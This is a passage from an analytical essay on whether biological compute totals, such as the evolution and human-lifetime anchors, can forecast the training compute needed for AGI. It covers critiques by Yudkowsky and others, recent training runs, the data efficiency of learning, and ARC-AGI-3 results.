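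The other evidence is timing. If people have one hour to pick several locks by trial and error, and we look only at those who succeed, every lock that normally takes much longer than an hour will have taken about the same time on average, however hard it is. About that much time will also be left at the end. Earth will probably stay habitable for about another billion years. If evolution had required many very unlikely steps, it should have finished closer to the deadline. Robin Hanson, an economist, calculated that with seven such steps, only 21% of the planets that produced intelligence would have done so as early as Earth did. By the same reasoning, probably at most one hard step occurred in the six million years since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees.

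Shulman and Bostrom concluded that the selection effect weakens the argument from evolution without destroying it. But their evidence limits the number of hard steps and provides much less information about how hard each step was.

That distinction matters when Erdil estimates the size of the correction. If intelligence needs N hard steps, the chance of completing them all in a time T grows roughly as T^N. Using Hanson's model of how far apart civilizations are, Erdil puts the chance at about one in 10^20 per planet over ten billion years. With ten hard steps, simulating one planet for 100 times as long would make up for those odds, because 100^10 is 10^20. The anchor would then rise by only two orders of magnitude, rather than the twenty needed to simulate 10^20 planets. With two hard steps it would rise by ten, and with one step by twenty. These figures are rough, because the formula holds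 only while the chance of success is small.

Ahuja and Schmidt think this correction is likely up to six orders of magnitude, but that it could be zero if the abilities that matter all evolved in the last ten million years, too quickly to have involved any hard step.

The table gives the sizes in their review. Jennifer Lin, Marius Hobbhahn and Eliezer Yudkowsky are other critics whose arguments they cover.

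| Proposed change | Estimated size | Resulting anchor |
|---|---|---|
| Add a simulated environment (Sempere) | 5 × 10^27 to 4 × 10^29 FLOP or more | Still 10^41 FLOP |
| Add an environment, bodies and a wider range of brain designs to search (Lin) | Upward, no figure | None |
| Simulate life at the level of molecules | 19 orders of magnitude | 10^60 FLOP |
| Allow for the selection effect (Erdil) | 0 to 6 orders of magnitude | 10^41 to 10^47 FLOP |
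| Count the computation that Earth's energy could support (Erdil) | 4 orders of magnitude | 10^45 FLOP |
| Allow for the inefficiency of evolutionary search (Hobbhahn) | Downward, no figure | Weight cut from 10% to 3% |
| Expect AGI to need a new approach to AI | Possibly much more than 30 years' delay (Lin), or a much earlier date (Yudkowsky) | Yudkowsky would discard the anchors |

### A limit based on energy

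Erdil's figure of 10^45 comes from a method that avoids counting animals. Earth absorbs about 4 × 10^24 joules a year from the Sun. The minimum energy for erasing one bit, known as the Landauer limit, is about 3 × 10^-23 joules at 3 degrees above absolute zero, so Earth's energy could pay for at most about 10^47 erasures a year. Erdil then reduced this for four reasons:

- One FLOP probably takes 100 to 1,000 erasures (two to three orders of magnitude).
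- Real physical systems are much less efficient than the limit (four to five orders).
- Most of the energy has nothing to do with evolution (two to three orders).
- Earth's surface is at about 300 degrees above absolute zero, and the minimum energy rises with temperature (two orders).

The reductions total 10 to 13 orders of magnitude. Erdil uses 11, which leaves 10^36 FLOP a year, or 10^45 FLOP over a billion years.

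Ahuja and Schmidt wanted a tighter limit, so they converted joules to FLOP at the efficiency of a human being. A brain that does 10^15 FLOP/s on 20 watts gets 5 × 10^13 FLOP from each joule. Counting the roughly 100 watts a person gets from food lowers this to 10^13. The average joule of sunlight surely produced less computation than either figure, since much of it is reflected back into space or absorbed by the air. They reported upper limits of 6 × 10^40 FLOP using the brain's efficiency and 2 × 10^40 using the body's, with best guesses of about 9 × 10^37 and 2 × 10^37. They suggested replacing Cotra's 10^41 with 2 × 10^40, the lower of the two limits.

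But the method they describe gives a much higher limit:

4 × 10^24 joules a year × 10^9 years × 5 × 10^13 FLOP per joule = 2 × 10^47 FLOP

This is about three million times their figure for the brain. To get from one to the other, you have to assume that only about one joule in three million went into computation. That could be right, since animals get very little of the Sun's energy and spend only part of it on their nervous systems. But the lower limit would then depend mostly on this fraction, which is much less certain than the energy Earth receives.

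The higher number is still a useful check on Cotra's count. At the brain's efficiency, 10^25 FLOP/s would take about 200 gigawatts, or less than two millionths of the energy Earth absorbs. Energy therefore doesn't rule out 10^41 FLOP, and it would allow a total about two million times larger. This limit applies only to what nature did, and Ahuja and Schmidt noted that simulating a process on a computer can take more energy than the process itself.

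### What kind of limit is it?

Cotra's figure of 10^41 FLOP is her median estimate if the evolution hypothesis is right, not a maximum, so about half of that distribution is higher. She thought there were straightforward ways to improve on evolution, which would justify a lower number, but she left the median where it was, a decision she called an "easy fudge". One reason was that she might have missed some computation, such as what happened before neurons evolved. Another was that her estimate for the long-horizon network was already 10^38 FLOP. Lowering the evolution estimate by several orders of magnitude would have put it below the long-horizon estimate, even though evolution is supposed to represent a less efficient search.

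She could see a case for raising her 10% chance of a still larger requirement to 25%, but not to 50% or more.

The evolution anchor is best understood as a soft upper limit, an amount of compute that would probably be enough if several assumptions hold. Researchers' search methods must be at least as good as natural selection. Simulating the environment must not take much more compute than simulating the brains, and intelligence must not have evolved on Earth through extreme luck. FLOP must also be a reasonable measure of what neurons contribute, which Ahuja and Schmidt doubted.

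The assumption about search has the most support, because machines have already acquired some evolved skills with much less compute. The environment probably wouldn't take too much compute either, if researchers are free to design it. Luck is much harder to rule out, because the correction for it depends on how many hard steps there were and how unlikely each one was. The requirement is therefore more likely to be below 10^41 FLOP than above it, but evolution's one success does not guarantee that the same amount of compute would succeed again.

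## Can a total taken from biology say how much training a machine needs?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the founders of AI safety as a field, argues in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (Yudkowsky, 2021) that machines and organisms use computation so differently that a total for one implies nothing about the other. Better counts of neurons and nematodes would narrow the uncertainty in the two totals, but in his view they would not help estimate how much training a machine needs.

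Yudkowsky compares computation to energy. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody concludes that an AGI needs 20 watts, or that AGI should have arrived once engineers could supply a computer with that much power. The comparison is obviously silly because we know that neurons use energy to pump ions across their membranes, while chips use it to switch transistors. Yudkowsky thinks people take the same comparison seriously for FLOP only because they don't know how a brain turns computation into thought, or how the first AGI will.

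### Moravec's forecast

Yudkowsky's historical example is Hans Moravec, a roboticist who estimated the brain's speed in his 1988 book *Mind Children*. Moravec started from the retina, which scientists understood best, and estimated 10^13 operations per second for the whole brain. He then extended the trend in computer speeds and expected a supercomputer to reach that speed by about 2010, which one did in 2008. According to Yudkowsky, Moravec also expected human-level AI around that time, but it didn't arrive.

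This is probably unfair to Moravec. His book predicted that a $10 million supercomputer would be fast enough for a humanlike machine before 2010, and a $1,000 personal computer in 2030. It also put human equivalence 40 years away, in 2028, but readers disagree about whether he meant the intelligent machines or only cheap enough hardware.

Moravec estimated that 10^13 operations per second would run a brain, but he didn't estimate the computation needed to produce one. If somebody had run a newborn's learning algorithm on the 2008 supercomputer at the brain's own speed, 32 years' worth of a brain's computation would have taken until 2040. Moravec had little reason to worry about this in 1988, when programmers generally wrote a chess program and ran it. Using millions of times more computation to train a program than to run it once became normal only with deep learning.

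Cotra's totals include the training that Moravec left out, but Yudkowsky thinks they repeat Moravec's mistake with a different quantity. Around 2006, somebody had already added up the computation of all brains before modern humans. Yudkowsky remembers the total as about 10^43 operations, and he dismissed it too.

In his view, the compute that AGI needs falls as researchers learn more, and AGI arrives when the rising supply of hardware meets that requirement. We can graph the supply of hardware, but we can't graph the growth of knowledge or the compute that each state of knowledge would require, and biology doesn't provide either of them.

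### Can compute make up for a worse method?

If extra compute usually makes up for a worse method, a total taken from biology is informative even when nobody knows which method will be used. Yudkowsky tested this idea against past AI progress. Cotra assumed that better algorithms halve the compute needed for a given result every two to three years, which reduces it by a factor of about 50 between 2006 and 2021. Techniques from 2006 should then reproduce any AI result of 2021 with about 50 times the compute used in 2021. Yudkowsky found this absurd because the neural networks of 2006 hardly improved when researchers made them bigger. The winning entry in 2007 for the Netflix Prize, a contest to predict film ratings, averaged the output of 107 models because nobody had a standard way to put that much effort into one large model and get a better answer.

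*Biological Anchors* (Alexander, 2022), a review of the dispute, includes several replies, one of them from Carl Shulman. He pointed out that the compute available for AI had grown by many orders of magnitude and the human labor by only a few, so compute probably explains more of the progress. Part of its effect is indirect, because more compute lets researchers run more experiments and find better methods.

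Paul Christiano compared how much hardware and software had contributed to progress in computer chess. With modern software, a team could have won the 1995 world computer championship with a fiftieth of the winner's compute. Modern hardware would have cut the cost by far more than a factor of 1,000, so hardware looks much more important by the 1995 standard of play. But old software can't reach the 2015 standard on any realistic amount of hardware, so software looks much more important by that standard.

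Mark Xu, an AI alignment researcher, suggested a model that accounts for both results. Each algorithm improves with more compute within a certain range, beyond which returns diminish steeply. Within that range, an old method might need ten times as much compute as a new one. If this is right, much of Yudkowsky's argument holds. We can infer little about a machine from a figure of 10^24 or 10^41 FLOP without knowing what kind of algorithm it will use.

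### An upper bound with a condition

A biological total is easier to defend as a conditional upper bound. Vanessa Kosoy, another alignment researcher, described the reasoning in the same discussion. If nature uses the best algorithm that anyone can find, machines should match its results once they have the same compute. If nature's algorithm is worse than ours, they should match it sooner. In short:

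If our method is at least as good as nature's, the compute we need is at most nature's total.

Engineers can probably match evolution's search, the method behind the evolution estimate of 10^41 FLOP. A newborn's learning algorithm, which is behind the lifetime estimate of 10^24 FLOP, is much harder to match.

Neither total is a lower bound. Yudkowsky is confident that a skilled enough designer could match a human mind with less computation than a brain uses. One of his reasons is that brains use about half a million times the minimum energy their computation requires at body temperature.

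Yudkowsky rejected even the upper bound, because it assumes that the architecture can reach human intelligence at all. He suspected that a GPT-style model as large as Cotra's calculation called for would stop improving not far beyond GPT-3, at about the level he expected of GPT-4. Models have since improved far beyond GPT-4, so his prediction now looks much too pessimistic, although nobody has tested it exactly because developers also changed how they train models. According to Astral Codex Ten, most of the assumptions in Cotra's report that contemporaries challenged have held up.

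He also admitted a tension in his position. If we can learn nothing about AGI from Cotra's totals, it's hard to see how he could know they are too high. He settled on two separate claims. The first was that the method is uninformative. The second, which rested on his own view of AI and was right, was that Cotra's dates were too late.

For people who insist on using biology, Yudkowsky suggested a scale with evolution at one end and a single brain at the other. With unlimited hardware in 1960, the quickest route to AGI might have been to evolve computer programs, using 10^43 operations. Gradient descent searches better than evolution does, and he thought it had lowered the requirement by about ten orders of magnitude, toward the single-brain end. That leaves about 10^33 operations, close to the middle of Cotra's table, and further discoveries should lower it more.

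Yudkowsky put the compute needed to run one brain at the lower end of the scale. Alexander instead uses a human childhood, in which an intelligent learner gets as much as it can from its experience, and this choice makes more sense for an estimate of training. The scale also fits the conditional upper bound, because researchers with better methods can manage with a lower total. But it can't be used to predict dates, because nobody knows when the next improvement will come or how large it will be. Yudkowsky called both ends of the scale bad anchors.

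### Cannell's model

Jacob Cannell, who had argued since 2015 that the brain is a general-purpose learning machine, disagrees with Yudkowsky's premise. He thinks brains and neural networks use computation in similar ways, so their totals are comparable. In 2022 he proposed that the capability of a flexible, efficient learner depends mainly on one number:

P = C × T

C is the computation in each step and T is the number of training steps, so for an artificial network P is its training compute. For most brains, Cannell multiplied the number of synapses by 100 steps per second and the time the animal takes to mature. A honeybee has about 10^9 synapses and matures in about 10^6 seconds, which gives 10^17 operations. His total for a human is 10^25, ten times the lifetime anchor, because he estimated the brain's speed at about 10^16 FLOP/s.

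He compared 17 brains, brain regions and networks, including these:

| Learner | Operations during training or growth |
|---|---|
| Roundworm | 10^11 |
| DQN, a network that plays Atari games | 4 × 10^15 |
| Honeybee | 10^17 |
| AlexNet, a network that classifies photographs | 5 × 10^17 |
| Visual cortex of an owl monkey | 10^21 |
| CLIP, a network that matches images with text | 10^21 |
| Cat | 2 × 10^21 |
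| Raven | 2 × 10^22 |
| VPT, a network that plays Minecraft | 5 × 10^22 |
| GPT-3 | 3 × 10^23 |
| Language areas of the human cortex | 10^24 |
| Human brain | 10^25 |

The order is plausible. The most persuasive comparisons are between a network and a brain region that does a similar job. CLIP recognizes objects about as well as a monkey's visual cortex might, and GPT-3 mastered grammar and much of the meaning of language with a little less compute than the brain's language areas use. Cannell also cited brain-imaging studies in which language models and the human cortex represented words in similar ways.

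The comparisons with whole animals are much weaker. VPT ranks above a cat and a raven only because its training took more compute. Cannell thought its intelligence was in many respects between theirs, since it can craft diamond tools in Minecraft. It learned that skill largely by copying human players. Rohin Shah, an organizer of a Minecraft competition for AI systems, rated it well below a cat. Cannell chose the examples and judged their abilities himself. They cover 14 orders of magnitude, so even large errors barely change the ranking. Epoch AI's estimate of CLIP's training compute, 10^22 FLOP, is ten times his, and using it makes the list look no worse.

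Cannell's full table also includes the computers that mined the cryptocurrency Ethereum between 2018 and 2022, which did the equivalent of about 5 × 10^28 FLOP without any learning. His rule therefore applies only to systems that already have a good learning algorithm, enough capacity and enough data. On this point he is closer to Yudkowsky than he first appears.

He differs in expecting good algorithms to follow soon after the hardware, because ideas are easy to come up with but take a lot of computing power to test. He also doubts that the human brain contains a special design still undiscovered. He argues that too few genetic changes separate humans from earlier apes for that, and that our brain looks like an ordinary primate brain that grew larger and trained for longer. He expected machines to match honeybees between 2012 and 2016, ravens between 2016 and 2024, and humans between 2026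 and 2032, and gave a 75% chance of AGI by 2032.

### What happened after training runs passed 10^24 FLOP

Training runs have now passed both the lifetime anchor and Cannell's higher figure. These are the first models above each threshold in Epoch AI's data, counting raw training compute with no adjustment for better algorithms:

| Threshold | First model above it | Date | Training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
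| 10^24 FLOP | FLAN 137B (Google) | September 2021 | 2.0 × 10^24 FLOP |
| 10^25 FLOP | GPT-4 (OpenAI) | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP |
| 10^26 FLOP | Grok 3 (xAI) | February 2025 | 3.5 × 10^26 FLOP |

These totals are estimates. If FLAN's is too high by a little more than a factor of two, the first model to cross 10^24 FLOP was either Baidu's ERNIE 3.0 Titan, which used almost exactly that much around the end of 2021, or Google's PaLM, which used 2.5 × 10^24 in April 2022.

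These early models could write fluent text, answer questions and follow simple instructions, but none was close to AGI. Cannell, who was optimistic about language models, wrote in 2022 that they still lacked long-term memory, coherence and general reasoning. GPT-4 was trained with about 21 times the compute of the lifetime anchor and was far from being able to do most people's jobs.

The leading models of late 2026 are much more capable. They often finish programming jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they have solved mathematical problems that had been open for decades.

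Grok 4's training run is the largest known, though developers seldom publish the training compute of their newest models. A run ten times larger would still be more than 13 orders of magnitude below the evolution anchor.

The early models rule out the claim that a human lifetime's compute is enough regardless of the algorithm. Ethereum mining had already ruled it out trivially, but the language models are better evidence because their developers were trying to make them intelligent. Either the usual training method is worse than the way a child learns, or the brain does far more computation than Carlsmith's central estimate. For Grok 4's training to equal one human lifetime, the brain would have to run at 5 × 10^17 FLOP/s. Carlsmith gave a 25% chance to speeds above 10^17 FLOP/s, so a faster brain is a possible explanation, but a worse training method is more likely.

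Cannell's model has done less badly. GPT-4's training compute passed his human total three years before the earliest date he gave for human-level machines, so matching the brain's compute clearly did not produce a human-level machine straight away. But he had expected software to lag behind hardware, and his forecast runs to 2032.

It is also very hard to argue that AGI needs evolution's total of 10^41 FLOP. Programming and mathematical research are among the most demanding things evolved brains do, and machines now do both with a tiny fraction of that compute, although they learned from human text, which evolved brains produced. Someone could still argue that an ability such as learning a new profession over several years requires a far larger search, but they would have to explain why that ability needs so much more compute than the rest.

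A lifetime's compute may still be enough with the right algorithm. Nobody has trained a machine on 10^24 FLOP with an algorithm as good as a newborn's, so none of these runs tested that possibility. Byrnes's argument assumes that researchers will discover such an algorithm, so the failures of ordinary language models don't weaken it.

The years since 2021 provide some evidence about how hard the algorithm is to find. Dozens of companies and laboratories have trained models with more than 10^24 FLOP. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, used 3.4 × 10^24 for its V3 model in 2024, on only 2,048 chips. Many researchers have therefore had enough hardware to try a better learning algorithm at the scale of a human lifetime, and none has announced one that learns as well as a child.

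## How much less efficiently than people do AI systems learn?

The lifetime anchor assumes a machine that learns as much from its experience as a growing person does. Existing systems need far more data. A leading language model trains on at least 100,000 times as many words as a person hears and reads by adulthood. But a brain does far more computation for each word, so the gap in FLOP, which the anchor counts, is much smaller. Once trained, the best models can also work out an unfamiliar game in fewer moves than a typical person.

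### Lifetimes of data

Cotra estimated that AlphaStar practiced for the equivalent of 10,000 human lifetimes of 32 years each. By the same measure, OpenAI Five, which plays the team video game Dota 2, played for 200 lifetimes, and GPT-3 read nonstop for about 100.

The AlphaStar figure may be about 30 times too high. A LessWrong essay, *dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*, recalculates it from DeepMind's description of the training run. Twelve groups of machines each generated about 25,000 steps of play a second for 44 days, and an average step covered 0.37 seconds of game time. The total is 13,300 years of game time, or about 400 lifetimes, whereas a person can become competitive at StarCraft II in less than a year.

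In *The data black hole at the center of AI* (June 2026), Dwarkesh Patel estimates that someone who hears and reads 2,000 words an hour takes in about 200 million by adulthood, while frontier models train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens. He calls this close to a million-fold difference, which is true only at the top of that range. DeepSeek-V3 trained on 14.8 trillion tokens and Meta's Llama 4 Scout on 40 trillion, which are 74,000 and 200,000 times his figure for a person. That figure may be too high, though. *Increasing The Performance of Cognitively Inspired Data-Efficient Language Models* (2023) cites an estimate that children hear 2 to 7 million words a year, or 36 to 126 million by age 18. The gap in language data for recent models is therefore roughly five to six orders of magnitude.

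Patel's other main example is driving, which a teenager learns in about 20 hours. Even if the 16 years before that count as training, he says, Waymo and Tesla have needed at least 1,000 to 10,000 times as much data. The mileage supports this for Tesla, whose customers have driven 10 billion miles with its system switched on. At 30 miles an hour, that is 330 million hours, or about 3,600 times the waking hours in 16 years. At the same speed, Waymo's 200 million miles on real roads are only about 70 times those waking hours, though it also trains on billions of simulated miles.

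### Is the comparison fair?

One common objection is that evolution pretrained people. Other objections concern what a child sees, the size of the brain and the experience people bring to a new task.

Words are a small part of what a child takes in. The LessWrong essay estimates that the eyes send about 12 million bits a second to the brain, or 2.4 × 10^15 bits by the age of 12. A frontier model's training text contains about 1.6 × 10^14 bits of information, so by this count a 12-year-old has received about 15 times as much data as the model.

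Patel and Byrnes both answer that people blind from birth miss nearly all of this data and are just as intelligent as everyone else. Byrnes, commenting on the essay, says the same of deafblind people and adds that a fair count would include the images in the models' training data. So the volume of visual data can't be what makes people intelligent, though vision may well help a child learn what words mean.

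The brain is also much larger than any current model, if one synapse counts as one parameter, and larger models learn more from each token. Patel's answer uses the Chinchilla scaling law, a formula that DeepMind researchers published in 2022 for a language model's error after training:

Error = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and the other letters are constants fitted to experiments. When developers split their compute optimally between size and data, the last two terms are about equal. An infinitely large model would have no middle term, so it could reach the same error with a data term twice as large. With β at about 0.28, that takes roughly a tenth as much data. If the law holds that far beyond the models it was fitted to, size can explain only about one of the five or six orders of magnitude. But the error measures how well a model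 predicts text, which people are bad at. Language models were already better than people at it by 2022, so a comparison based on this error is an imprecise guide to other abilities.

The objection about earlier experience is harder to dismiss. In 2018, Rachit Dubey and colleagues tested how much such experience matters by disguising the objects in a simple video game, so that players couldn't recognize a ladder or a monster by sight. People then took more than 20 minutes to finish, up from under 2. A network trained from scratch has this disadvantage in every game, and it also lacks the understanding of space and physics that the players still had.

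Byrnes agrees that it is unfair to compare a teenager's driving lessons with all of Waymo's data. In the fairer test he proposes, a general learning algorithm gets the equivalent of 18 years in virtual worlds, along with videos and books, and then 30 hours of driving practice. He argues that no existing algorithm would pass, because otherwise somebody would already have built self-driving cars that way. The essay gives a probability of about 60% that a much larger version of an existing game-playing algorithm could learn to drive as well as a person from around two years of varied driving. It also attributes the companies' need for so many miles to the small computers in cars. Tesla's computer has room for about 32 billion parameters, thousands of times fewer than the brain has synapses. That may explain the need for so many miles, but it doesn't show that a larger network would pass Byrnes's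 test.

### The gap in computation is smaller

With a fixed number of FLOP, a learner that takes in less data can do more computation on each item. A brain that does 10^24 FLOP over a lifetime and takes in 200 million words does about 5 × 10^15 FLOP per word, which is five seconds of brain activity at 10^15 FLOP/s.

Training a language model takes about six FLOP per token for each parameter in use. DeepSeek-V3 uses 37 billion of its parameters on any one token, so training it takes about 2.2 × 10^11 FLOP per token. A brain uses more than 20,000 times as much compute per word.

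| Learner | Words or tokens | Total compute | Compute per word or token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 2 × 10^8 | 10^24 FLOP | 5 × 10^15 FLOP |
| GPT-3 | 3 × 10^11 | 3 × 10^23 FLOP | 10^12 FLOP |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 1.5 × 10^13 | 3.4 × 10^24 FLOP | 2 × 10^11 FLOP |

DeepSeek-V3 therefore trained on 74,000 times as much language as a person, but with 3.4 times as much computation. GPT-3 used 1,500 times as much language as a person and less than a third as much computation. Neither model can do everything an adult can, so we can't infer from these ratios how much compute matching an adult would take. The brain's computation also supports seeing, moving and everything else it does, and Carlsmith's estimate of the brain's speed could be wrong by a factor of 100 either way. Still, a 74,000-fold gap in data doesn't imply a similar gap in compute.

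Developers have had good reason to use a lot of data and little computation per token, since text was plentiful and chips were expensive. A machine that gathers its own experience may not be able to do the same, because it can gather experience only at a limited rate. It would need to learn more from each piece of data, probably by doing more computation on it.

### Training on a child's share of text

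The BabyLM Challenge, an annual research competition, tests how much a model can learn from about as many words as a child hears. In its standard tracks, according to *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026), models train on at most 10 million or 100 million words and may go through them up to ten times, with no limit on FLOP. One of its tests, BLiMP, checks whether a model prefers the grammatical sentence in a pair.

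*Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025) reports that the first round's winning systems beat Llama 2 on the challenge's own tests. Meta had trained Llama 2 on about 2 trillion tokens, 20,000 times as much text as the larger track allows. The amount of language a child encounters therefore seems to be enough for a network to learn a good deal of grammar. The result doesn't show that it's enough to learn what a 13-year-old knows and can do, because the challenge doesn't test that.

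The second round's results were less encouraging. *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* (2024) reports a strong correlation between a system's training FLOP and its performance, even with so little data. In a new track where models learned from images as well as text, no entry beat the baseline systems. If children learn efficiently because they can see the world, nobody in the competition had found a way to give models that advantage.

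In 2025 the best system on ordinary language tasks in the 10-million-word track learned by filling in hidden words. It changed which words were hidden during training, presumably to get more practice on those it still predicted poorly. For the fourth round, Gul, Cotterell and colleagues (2026, *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual*) kept both word limits and added a track in English, Dutch and Chinese.

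*Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) examines how much unlimited computation could improve a model trained on 200 million tokens, Patel's figure for a person. The method trains several large networks separately, each on repeated passes through the text with stronger safeguards against memorizing it, and combines their predictions. With unlimited compute, it is projected to do as well as the standard method would with about five times as much text. A single network an eighth of their combined size can be trained to imitate them and keep most of the benefit of using several. In a separate experiment with mathematical text, the method was 17.5 times as data-efficient as ordinary continued training.

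Another approach is to generate more training text from existing text. The LessWrong essay describes work by Yang and colleagues (2025), who trained a model to write one document from another on a similar subject, then used it to produce the extra text. Training on it achieved up to about 60% of the improvement that 20 times as much original text would have given.

These are useful gains, but even 17.5 is small next to 100,000. The methods also use many more FLOP for each word that a person wrote, because they involve training several large networks or generating a second set of documents. That is what you would expect if machines have to approach the brain's FLOP per word before they can approach its data efficiency, though a better algorithm might avoid some of the extra computation.

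### Learning games in a few hours

Reinforcement learning has come much closer to human data efficiency, at least in simple games. EfficientZero V2, published in 2024, learned 26 Atari games from about two hours of play in each. On a scale where random play scores 0 and a human player scores 1, its median score was 1.29. It beat the human in 15 of the games. It failed badly in others, especially those that require a lot of exploration before any reward. In *Private Eye* it scored 100 points, against about 70,000 for the human.

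EfficientZero V2 learns so much from two hours of play because it builds a model of the game and practices inside it. Patel's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* notes that the original EfficientZero plays dozens of simulated steps for each step in the real game. Whether it learns as efficiently as a person depends on whether the simulated steps count as experience.

Byrnes thinks imagined practice should count when comparing how efficiently AI systems and people learn. His example is AlphaZero, which played 40 million games against itself. Even if it could have learned the rules from 100 real games and imagined the rest, he would still consider the 40 million important to how it learns, because people don't practice anywhere near that much in their heads. That is a good point for comparing algorithms with brains. But if real experience is scarce or slow, needing only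 100 real games would be an enormous improvement. Imagined practice also takes computation, so all of it counts toward a total in FLOP.

Dreamer 4, a 2025 system, applied the same idea to Minecraft. It learned a simulator of the game from 2,500 hours of recorded human play, then learned to find diamonds by practicing only inside the simulator. It did better than earlier systems that used 100 times as much data. The simulator kept most of its ability to predict what an action would do even when only 100 of the 2,500 hours included the players' key presses.

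Robots haven't made the same progress. Patel points out that a person can learn to operate an unfamiliar robot arm by remote control within hours, while millions of hours of recorded demonstrations have not been enough to make robots good at complex, open-ended tasks. Learning to simulate one video game is much easier than learning to simulate a kitchen.

### How much does one attempt teach?

Language models mostly do RL without a learned simulator, so they learn mainly from whether each real attempt succeeded. In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025), Oxford philosopher Toby Ord estimated how little information this provides.

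In pretraining, a model gains about 3 bits of information from each token for most of the training run. In RL with a pass-or-fail check, a whole attempt yields at most one bit, and only when the model succeeds half the time. The result is more predictable at higher success rates, so it yields about 0.47 bits at 90% and only 0.08 bits at 99%.

Attempts are also long. DeepSeek's R1 model used 12,000 to 23,000 tokens on problems from a mathematics competition, so it received less than 0.0001 bits of information per token. Ord guessed a million tokens per attempt for programming tasks that take a person about an hour and a half. RL on tasks like these provides roughly a millionth as much information per token as pretraining, or less.

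Ord cautioned that the figures are upper limits on what a model could learn, and that some bits are worth much more than others. For example, knowing whether a program works is more useful than knowing the exact wording of a stranger's forum comment. A grade that allows partial marks can also provide more than one bit. His best guess was that RL would produce deep skill in the areas developers choose to train, with less of the unexpected breadth that pretraining gave.

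His limit applies to what an agent learns from reward, but an agent can also learn from everything else it observes. Dreamer 4 learned from each frame of video by predicting the next one, as a language model learns from each word. So the limit is a serious problem for agents that learn only from success and failure, but a much less serious one for the kind of agent Silver and Sutton want, if it learns to predict the consequences of its actions.

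### Learning inside a trained model

Everything so far concerns the outer loop, the slow process that produces a model. In the inner loop, a trained model learns within a session from whatever its user shows it, without any change to its parameters. One reply to Patel, *I agree with Dwarkesh that the million-fold sample efficiency gap is real*, accepts his figure but says that he measured the wrong loop. The distinction might matter because, as Patel himself has explained, a company pays for training once and spreads the cost over billions of sessions, so it can afford a very wasteful outer loop if the inner loop works well.

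ARC-AGI-3, a set of 135 small interactive games, tests the inner loop. The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that runs tests of machine intelligence, released it in March 2026. Each game takes place on a grid of colored cells, and the player acts by pressing one of a few keys or clicking on a cell (*ARC-AGI-3*, 2026). The player gets no instructions and has to discover the rules and the goal. Later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones.

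The score depends on how many actions a player needs. For each level, the formula is:

Level score = (human actions ÷ model's actions)^2

A model that needs 10 times as many actions as the human baseline scores 1% for the level. The baseline is roughly the median number of actions among people who finished the level. The foundation describes the games as 100% solvable by humans, by which it means that at least two of the ten people who tried each game finished it.

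Scores rose from near zero to nearly perfect in eight months. Most of the scores below come from ARC Prize's *Results* and *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The November figures for the standard setup come from Zvi Mowshowitz's reviews of the two models that month.

| Model | Date (2026) | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.5% | None reported |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | None reported by ARC Prize |
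| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 79% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |

The two setups differ mainly in memory. In the standard setup, a model's private reasoning disappears after each action and it keeps only the notes it chooses to write down, as The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports. The adapted setup preserves that reasoning and condenses it when it gets long. This is arguably the fairer comparison with people, who remember what they were thinking a moment ago, though the standard setup is better for comparing models with each other. In the adapted setup, GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average.

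Cotra estimated that training a model to learn a new video game as fast as a person would take 2 × 10^25 FLOP. (Her report prints the calculation with 10^11 parameters instead of 3 × 10^9, which would give 4 × 10^26 FLOP.) She assumed an hour per game, but the designers of ARC-AGI-3 aimed for games of at most 20 minutes, for which her formula gives about 8 × 10^24 FLOP. Training GPT-4 (2023) took more than that. Grok 4 took about 60 times as much, and a later model in the same family, Grok 4.20, still scored only 0.1% on ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026.

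Cotra's estimate may therefore be too low, but the evidence is weak. She imagined a small network trained specifically to learn new games, while these are general models that learned mostly from text. The standard setup also probably hid some of what the earlier models could do, and the amount of compute behind GPT-6 Astra is not public. The scores do show that an outer loop with very poor data efficiency can produce an inner loop that needs less experience than a person, at least in games like these.

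Three things limit how much further the result goes:

- **Practice on similar games.** The foundation believes that frontier models had trained heavily on puzzles like those in its two earlier tests. Google's Gemini 3, for instance, used the tests' color code although the prompt hadn't mentioned it. If developers did the same with interactive games after March, their models would have learned in training part of what ARC-AGI-3 expects them to work out on the spot. The private games differ from the public ones to make this harder.
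- **What an action count leaves out.** Thinking is free in the scoring. GPT-6 Astra's best run cost almost $19,000, or about $340 for each of the 55 games, while human testers earned about $13 for each game they tried, plus a bonus for finishing. *Beyond Answers, Traces, and Efficiency* (2026) adds that a model can match people's action counts without having formed the same ideas about the game. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) argues that scores depend more on how well a system perceives the grid than on how well it plans. The foundation disagrees, because Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97% on one game when researchers gave it a suitable strategy.
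- **The games themselves.** They are short, follow fixed rules and have a definite end. ARC Prize does not consider a perfect score proof of AGI.

Amodei expects learning within a session to make up for inefficient training, and ARC-AGI-3 supports that for tasks that take minutes. But learning a job takes months, and memory becomes a problem in a session that long. Patel calculated that Meta's Llama 3 70B stores about 320 kilobytes for each token in a session, but only 0.075 bits in its parameters for each token of training text, 35 million times less. Storing so much detail may be why models learn so well within a session, but it also means a session can't simply go on for years.

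To keep what it learned in a session, a model would have to transfer it into its parameters. One method under study trains the original model to match the predictions of the copy that has been through the session. So far, systems that learn from use need huge numbers of similar examples. Cursor, which makes a code editor, updates its autocomplete model from more than 400 million requests a day, and uses all of them to teach it one thing, which edits programmers will accept. One employee's week at work might be enough to teach a new colleague, but it contains far too few examples for that kind of training.

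## Does pretraining on human text stand in for evolution?

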